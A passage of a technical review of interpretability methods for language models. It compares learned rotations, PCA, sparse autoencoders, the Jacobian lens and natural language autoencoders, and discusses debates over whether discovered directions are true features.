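| Variable | Learned rotation | Coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder entries | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 74% | 69% | 72% | 55% | 47% |
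| Carried digit | 54% | 47% | 37% | 38% | 35% |
| Continent | 75% | 68% | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| Country | 58% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| Language | 63% | 58% | 53% | 55% | 47% |

Learned rotations did best here and in most of the other tests. This shows that useful directions exist away from the axes, but the method had the advantage of learning directions for exactly these variables.

More surprisingly, autoencoder entries and principal components generally did no better than plain coordinates, although principal components were slightly ahead for the position of the answer. Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates neurons, but on these tasks they are entries of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in principle. The mask can also select many coordinates at once. The coordinates' success therefore doesn't mean that they are individually interpretable. A mask over randomly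 rotated axes would show whether the original axes matter, but the benchmark doesn't include this baseline.

The carried digit was the hardest variable. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, copying the carried digit from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B all methods were near chance, and in Llama the best layer reached 65%. The models may not carry digits, or they may represent the carried digit nonlinearly, perhaps like the onion representations in small recurrent networks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear maps substantially improved the results for such variables in a competition based on the benchmark.

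### A basis built from gradients

Unlike interchange interventions, gradients don't require a hypothesis about which variables the model computes. The Jacobian between two layers is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the later activation vector changes with entry j of the earlier one. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the earlier vector gives the approximate change in the later one.

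In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq and colleagues use Jacobians to choose new axes for each layer, aiming for each new coordinate to interact with as few coordinates in the next layer as possible. They align the axes with the Jacobian's singular vectors, order them by their effect on the next layer, and drop those that do not affect the output.

Suppose the later layers in the running example read only along A's reading direction, (0.96, 0.28). The Jacobian then has a single row proportional to that direction, so that is its only singular vector with any effect. The method would keep this direction and discard the perpendicular one, even if the activations varied greatly along the latter. PCA would do the opposite if that variance were large enough.

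The method isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification. It did not work well on GPT-2 Small or a one-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Interactions between features were sometimes sparser than with PCA, but still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. One possible reason is superposition, which no basis can fully capture.

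### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates what a direction makes a model more likely to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by averaging the Jacobian from one layer of the residual stream to the last:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method averages the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, token positions, and effects on the current and later tokens. A Jacobian for a single prompt would mix a vector's general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses that vector in that prompt, while averaging keeps mostly the general tendency.

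To interpret an activation vector h, the lens multiplies it by J, rescales the result as the model would, and takes the dot product with each token's output vector u. The tokens with the highest scores form a short description of h. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and so assumes that all layers use the same coordinates.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five while introspecting deeply, it wrote only the count. In the middle layers, the lens returned words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". Interventions suggest that such words reflect something the model uses. When the components that the lens identifies were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on complex reasoning it had to do internally.

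The lens also provides a vector for each token, Jᵀu, and these vectors form an overcomplete set. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses them to describe directions found by other means. It ranks tokens by the dot product of their vectors with each direction, and approximates the direction as a sum of a few token vectors with non-negative weights.

Each token vector is a gradient, so it is a reading direction. Its dot product with a direction d estimates how much adding d would raise the token's score. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes interventions that add the token vectors to activations. Adding a token vector, like adding any reading direction, can also strengthen other features.

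The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, although extensions handle some longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. How well it works may also depend on the model. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Both models are far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this result limits where the lens is useful more than it contradicts the original findings.

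### When a patch succeeds along the wrong direction

A successful interchange intervention is evidence that the model uses the direction, but does not prove it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that an intervention can also succeed along a mixture of two directions that play no part in the model's normal computation.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

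hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant: it could change the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 both varies with the input and affects the output.

If a base has x = 1 and a source has x = 3, we can patch along the equal mix of units 1 and 2, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's projection onto this direction is 0.71 and the source's is 2.12, so the patch adds 1.41 times the direction, which raises each of the two units by 1. The difference of 2 in the ignored unit has therefore raised the dormant unit by 1, and because the dormant unit has a weight of 2, the output changes by 2.

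| Component copied from the source | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| unit 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

The mixture passes the test as well as unit 3 does, although it combines a unit that varies but has no effect on the output with one that can affect the output but doesn't vary. A search that rewards only the right output therefore won't favor unit 3 over the mixture.

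In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block maps its 3,072 neurons to 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space have no effect on anything later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues tested the model on unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention modules, not MLP blocks, pass on information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues nonetheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction for this information in the neurons of one MLP block, and for another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that later components do not read. For the residual stream direction, they counted only the three attention modules most responsible for the answer as later components.

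The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores and how often it switched the answer. A 100% reduction means the scores are equal on average.

| Component copied | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 14% | 0.2% |
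| Whole residual-stream vector | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 128% | 63% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when the part with no influence of its own is removed, as expected from the toy network. Copying all the block's neurons does not help either. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

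The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction those three attention modules are most sensitive to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The residual stream is a safer place to search because every earlier component's contribution to a token passes through it, so a patch cannot open a second path alongside the real one.

### The reply

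In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how the network represents information, and that the proposed check can reject directions that everyone accepts.

Their example is unit 3 of the same toy network. Its axis, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part does not affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Using only the second part in the patching formula moves the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. Unit 3 therefore loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

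This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output reaches 3. But rescaling does the same for the bad mixture, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, while unit 3 keeps only 20%. The check therefore fails to pick out the right direction in the toy network either way.

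Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden units can swap the roles of the good and bad directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model, so the objection is stronger there.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard switching 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they object to measuring success by the gap in scores. If a patch lowered the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap would shrink by about half, but the answer would not change. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half the gap matters even if it cannot switch the answer alone.

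An earlier experiment found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair. This is a good reason to train on many examples and test on new ones. But their objection doesn't explain the results for names, because those came from a test set with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

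The two groups agree on where the information about name order is. Wu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after the same layer and 4% in its MLP neurons. In their results, the information also comes mainly from that layer's attention modules.

### Why the restriction to linear maps matters

A more flexible map can exploit much more accidental structure than a rotation can. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of distributed alignment search in which any invertible function can replace the rotation. An invertible matrix that need not preserve angles could give A and B in the running example separate axes, which a rotation cannot. A nonlinear function could also straighten a curve or an onion representation.

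Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the function is unrestricted. The test then can't show which algorithm a network implements.

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without ever carrying a digit, but produces a different activation vector for each sum. An unrestricted function can compute the carried digit, 1, from the vector for 17 + 25 and store it in one coordinate of its output. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the inverse function can return a vector very close to the one for 15 + 17, so the network outputs 32. The intervention succeeds for every pair of sums because the function computes the carried digit, although the network never does.

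A successful alignment is therefore informative largely because the map is restricted to be linear, and a rotation can compute very little by itself. But the restriction will hide any features that are not linear, while a more complex map might compute the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks, because a more complex map can nearly always achieve higher accuracy. Testing on new inputs detects a map that has only memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned to do the calculation.

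The same doubt applies to the nonlinear maps that improved the results on MIB. They may have found variables that rotations miss, or they may have computed part of the answer themselves, and either could explain the higher accuracy. Running the same maps on untrained networks, as Geiger and colleagues did with rotations, would at least show how accurate the maps can be when the network has learned nothing.

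## Deciding which directions count as features

Every method for finding feature directions builds a definition of a feature into its objective. PCA searches for directions with high variance, ICA for independent components, and sparse dictionary learning for descriptions with few active entries. Label-based methods search for directions that match a human concept, and intervention-based methods search for directions that affect the output. Finding directions that fit a method's definition therefore does not confirm that the definition is right. For example, PCA finds directions of greatest variance in any data, and ICA returns components even from pure noise.

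Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) argue in *Decomposing Activations into Features* that the search can still be informative because the true features should have some property that an arbitrary set of directions would be very unlikely to have. For example, it might be possible to rebuild every activation vector from a few active directions. A set with such a property is probably close to the true features. The argument is weaker if the property is common, which researchers can check by looking for it where there are no features to find.

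### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose the later layers in the running example take their input only along A's reading direction, so French text affects the output but cooking does not. The definitions then select different directions from the same data.

| Definition of a feature | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Greatest variance | "French minus cooking" and "French plus cooking" |
| Independent and non-Gaussian | French, cooking |
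| Few entries active at once, in a large dictionary | French, cooking and possibly "French and cooking together" |
| Match with a human label | whichever property the researcher labelled |
| Effect on the output | French |

Cooking should count as a feature if the goal is to learn what information the network holds, but not if the goal is to explain the network's output.

The conflict between independence and sparsity grows with the number of combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry per colour and one per shape has six entries and needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with one entry per combination has nine entries and needs only one. The second dictionary is sparser, although the network represents colour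 and shape separately.

### Features that do not form a dictionary

Lucius Bushnaq, who also worked on the local interaction basis, argues that even a correct list of features may not work as a dictionary. He separates three assumptions that researchers often make together:

- The value of each feature is a single number.
- A projection of the activation vector approximately recovers that number.
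- The activation vector is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its value.

The third assumption does not follow from the other two, and Bushnaq thinks it is probably false. He imagines a language model with features for 1,000 animals, all in a 50-dimensional part of activation space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same dimensions, so the vector for "elephant" is a combination of attributes. Some parts of the model take their input along the elephant direction, for instance to retrieve facts about elephants. Others take it along an attribute direction, for instance using furriness to predict that someone with allergies could have a problem. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies. The model uses all 1,050 features, and each can be read with a projection.

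A two-dimensional example shows why the directions for size, furriness and elephant don't form a dictionary together. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.96, 0.28). When the text mentions an elephant, the vector can be written exactly as elephant at strength 1, or as size at 0.96 plus furriness at 0.28. Adding all three at those strengths gives (1.92, 0.56), twice the correct vector. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then the dictionary gives elephant a strength of 0.5, while the model uses a strength of 1.

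Choosing only one of the two sets doesn't solve the problem. With a dictionary of animals, a part of the model that reads size would appear to connect to all 1,000 animals. With a dictionary of attributes, a part that reads "elephant" would appear to connect to 50 attributes.

Other researchers objected that the attributes are the real features, because the model could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same 50 attribute values. "Elephant" would then be shorthand for a common combination of attributes. Bushnaq accepts that the model could not give an elephant arbitrary attributes, but replies that calling the attributes basic does not make the parts of the model that read "elephant" easier to understand. Neither would describing everything in terms of neurons. He suggests starting from the weights instead, splitting them into simple circuits and seeing which directions each circuit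 reads and writes. His example is a thought experiment, and it is unclear how often real models work this way.

### Artificial data with known features

Researchers know the true features when they create the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors, each with the correct number of entries and the correct average number of active entries.

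When the features varied in frequency, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK recovered only 7–9%. (BatchTopK limits the number of active entries across a batch of inputs instead of on each input.) Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An autoencoder can reconstruct well while failing to recover most of the features, because some features are active far more often than others. The rarest features were active on about three inputs in a million and the most common on 6%, so the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity.

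This explanation doesn't work for a second experiment, in which every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many entries can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

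The test is hard because the data had only 100 dimensions. Compressed sensing requires dimensions in proportion to K ln(N/K), which is about 101 here. For Llama 3.1 8B, that quantity was about 380, and the model has 4,096 dimensions. The 7–9% is therefore a poor estimate of how much autoencoders recover from language models. But TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency problem was solvable, and explained variance alone would not have revealed that the other designs had failed.

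### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that had little opportunity to learn features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the normal way, and others with one of three restrictions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary entries stay at random directions, and only the encoder learns.
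- With a frozen encoder, the reading directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the entries can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

The best restricted version came close to the fully trained one on every downstream measure. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the RAVEL benchmark. The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini used a description to distinguish text that activates an entry from random text, so guessing would score 0.5.

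These figures come from different restricted versions, none of which matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The table gives averages over three training runs of a BatchTopK autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one entry | Probing with five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
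| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in the two models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-entry probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Some of the ties on editing are uninformative, because every version, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, about the same as an intervention that changes nothing.

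The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. An entry can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is its random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, while a random direction in this model typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Training can also change the encoder freely, so the reading directions can be accurate even when the writing directions are not.

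A tighter limit weakens this objection, because at a minimum similarity of 0.95, an entry's overlap with such a feature can be at most 0.31. Under this limit, variance explained fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores therefore depend surprisingly little on whether the dictionary entries point along features.

Heap and colleagues (2025) randomized a whole language model. Korznikov and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders find features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. One possible reason is that a random transformer still produces similar activation vectors whenever the same word appears. A dictionary entry can then respond to that word and receive a clear description, although the regularity is in the text and not in anything the model learned. Clear descriptions are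 therefore less surprising than Hänni and colleagues assume in their argument.

### Agreement between training runs

If a method finds features that are really in the network, it should find the same ones each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights, and the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

The other 70% may still be correct. If each run's entries were a random sample from a longer list of real features, a 30% overlap would mean the list was about 3.3 times as long as the dictionary. A circle or curve could also produce disagreement, because each run might divide it at different points. But someone with only one dictionary cannot tell these cases from entries that training produced by accident.

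In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths on almost every input, apart from order and sign. The definition doesn't depend on knowing the true features, so researchers can test it on any model.

The strengths must also agree, because a stable dictionary is not enough, as Nelson and colleagues prove. In the running example with three features, A and B, both at strength 1, together give the same activation vector as C at −1.11 and B at 0.05, and both descriptions use two dictionary entries. Two encoders could therefore share a perfect dictionary and still disagree about which features are present.

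Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to identifiability and change the standard TopK design to address them:

1. Strengths cannot be negative, so dictionaries often contain pairs of entries that point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues allow negative strengths, and a single entry can then do the work of both.
2. Entries that are active together may overlap too much. The restricted isometry condition from compressed sensing would prevent this, but checking every possible combination of entries is not feasible. They require it only for combinations that occur in the data.
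3. An encoder with one linear map is too simple to find the best sparse description.

If the restricted condition holds and the data contain varied enough combinations of entries, the strengths are nearly identifiable. In experiments, the new design was more stable than standard TopK autoencoders and reconstructed activations more accurately.

Allowing negative strengths also has a drawback, because requiring non-negative strengths rules out the false description with C at −1.11 in the running example. The example also violates the restricted condition, because three directions in a plane can cancel one another.

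Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features, as Nelson and colleagues point out, but it isn't sufficient. In the two-feature example, PCA would return "French minus cooking" from every large sample, even though that isn't one of the true features. ICA has an identifiability theorem which guarantees that it recovers the true sources, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

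Hänni and colleagues proposed a test of whether a layer has more features than dimensions. A researcher would retrain only the weights into and out of that layer, keep the rest of the network fixed, and compare the directions each method finds before and after. If methods that assume few features, such as PCA, found the same directions both times, that would be evidence for few features, whereas if only sparse dictionaries did, that would be evidence for many.

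### What larger dictionaries change

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, using dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries.

To test completeness, they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An entry with new information should reduce the reconstruction error, while one that duplicates existing entries should increase it, because the reconstruction then counts the same information twice. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with all 768 entries of the smallest dictionary. One of the 657 responded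 to "make sure", and the closest entries in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Researchers tested whether a dictionary's entries break down into simpler parts by training a second autoencoder on their directions, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. The second autoencoder represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked out the original entry from five candidates 73% of the time. The parts resembled entries of smaller dictionaries, which suggests that large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features.

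However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein. Even if they explained all of it, "Einstein" could still be a feature. In Bushnaq's example, the elephant direction is exactly a sum of attributes, and the model still uses it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of "atoms", and that sparse combinations of atoms do not nearly cancel. They prove that if the data include every combination of K atoms with sufficiently varied strengths, any other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly must allow at least K active entries per vector, and at least 2K if it has fewer entries in total than the list of atoms.

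The example of colours and shapes doesn't meet the condition on combinations, so it doesn't contradict this claim, even though its nine-entry dictionary needs one active entry instead of two. No shape in the example is both red and blue, and colour and shape never vary in strength. If they did, a single "blue square" entry could not describe something strongly blue and only slightly square. How far the claim applies to real text therefore depends largely on how freely features combine there.

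Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should still recover the most common ones. An atom is certain to appear in the dictionary once its frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit. As dictionaries grow, they should keep the atoms they have and add rarer ones.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that software can compare texts. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, meaning an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A random direction's best match among 131,072 others would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

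Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, while principal components shared at most 15%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat here, because its components are nearly arbitrary when several directions have similar variance. In a more demanding test, which compared the two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 entries (8%) had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7.

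The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. For one of the embedding models, the table tracks the dictionary entry that best detected inputs starting with "a". It shows what share of the inputs with each two-letter beginning activated that entry.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
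| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each replaced part of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general entry worked again alongside the specific ones. The dip at the middle size disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active entries.

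### Why the two studies differ

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | mainly GPT-2 Small's residual stream, one vector per token | two embedding models, one vector per text |
| Active entries per vector | 35 to 44 | 32 to 128, rising with dictionary size |
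| Main question | Are the entries of larger dictionaries new or composite? | Do the entries of smaller dictionaries persist? |

Both answers could be true of the same dictionaries. If 70% of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary persist in one with 131,072 entries, they make up only about 2% of the larger dictionary, and many of its other entries could still be combinations like "Einstein".

The number of active entries may explain more. Peng and colleagues attribute composite entries to too few active entries per input, and Leask and colleagues kept that number near 40 at every dictionary size. Repeating the breakdown of "Einstein" on residual-stream dictionaries with many more active entries could test this explanation. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

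Neither study shows that the entries are features the model uses. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer could use one direction and ignore another. The theory also assumes that one list of features adds up to the activation vector, which Bushnaq doubts.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers usually use the tests in SAEBench to compare autoencoders. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of the scores with the true quality of autoencoders trained on artificial data.

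Two tests failed. Targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.094 when the test removed 50 entries, but two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. The other test, spurious correlation removal, starts from a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on texts in which every doctor is a man. It removes the entries most associated with the irrelevant property, in this case gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. This score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, even at the standard setting. On artificial data, better autoencoders tended to score worse when the test removed many entries.

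Chanin also trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Different measures ranked very different autoencoders in a fairly similar order (average correlation 0.44), but they hardly agreed on these similar variants (0.08). Many published claims that one design is slightly better than another may therefore reflect chance.

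In the audit, Chanin found that two single scores from probing with one entry must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen random decoder was 0.03, which is too small. For probing with five entries, the threshold was 0.012 and the gap was 0.05, so the trained autoencoder did reliably better on this more precise test.

### Using several tests for each direction

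Researchers can check each direction with several tests that fail in different ways, rather than rely on a single definition. In the running example, where only French affects the output, four tests are enough to distinguish three candidate directions.

| Test | "French minus cooking" (PC1) | Cooking | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reappears in a new sample | yes | yes | yes |
| Accuracy at detecting a labelled property | 99% (French) | 100% (cooking) | 100% (French) |
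| Changing it changes the output | yes | no | yes |
| Changing it leaves the other property alone | no | yes | yes |

PC1 passes three of the four tests but fails the last, because adding it to an activation vector raises French by 0.61 and lowers cooking by the same amount. A researcher who had not thought to label cooking would miss this failure, so the result depends on which properties the researcher checks. Interventions can also produce false positives, such as when a patch succeeds by activating a dormant direction.

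Shi and colleagues propose a six-level scale for matching claims about features to the evidence, instead of deciding once and for all whether something is a feature. The scale runs from the claim that a property is present in the activation vector to the claim that it explains the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

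### Judging methods by their usefulness

Another response is to set aside the question of which features are true and judge methods by what people can do with them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind now grounds its work in tasks relevant to AI safety that it can test on today's models. One influence on him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated.

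It is easier to measure how useful a direction is than to establish what it represents, and measuring usefulness allows a fair comparison with simple alternatives such as prompting. But a direction can be useful for the wrong reason. The probe that identified ChatGPT's writing by its punctuation worked on that dataset but would fail on text with different punctuation. To predict how a model will behave in new situations, researchers still need to know what a direction represents.

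### Descriptions instead of a fixed list

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without a fixed list of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that a sparse autoencoder can describe an activation vector only as a weighted sum of its own entries. They replace the list of strengths with ordinary text:

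1. A language model called the verbaliser takes in an activation vector and writes a description of it.
2. Another model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make them.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on summaries of text, because the verbaliser otherwise writes nonsense. After this stage the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and after full training they explain 60% to 80%.

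The method can also produce a direction from an edited description, without needing a dictionary entry for it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" in about half of the attempts.

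The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

This approach has its own version of the circularity, because the objective rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true. The reconstructor is built from the same model, so a description that paraphrases the input could produce a similar vector without identifying what the model represents. Some descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is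 usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and check important ones by other means, such as interventions, changes to the prompt or a search of the training data.
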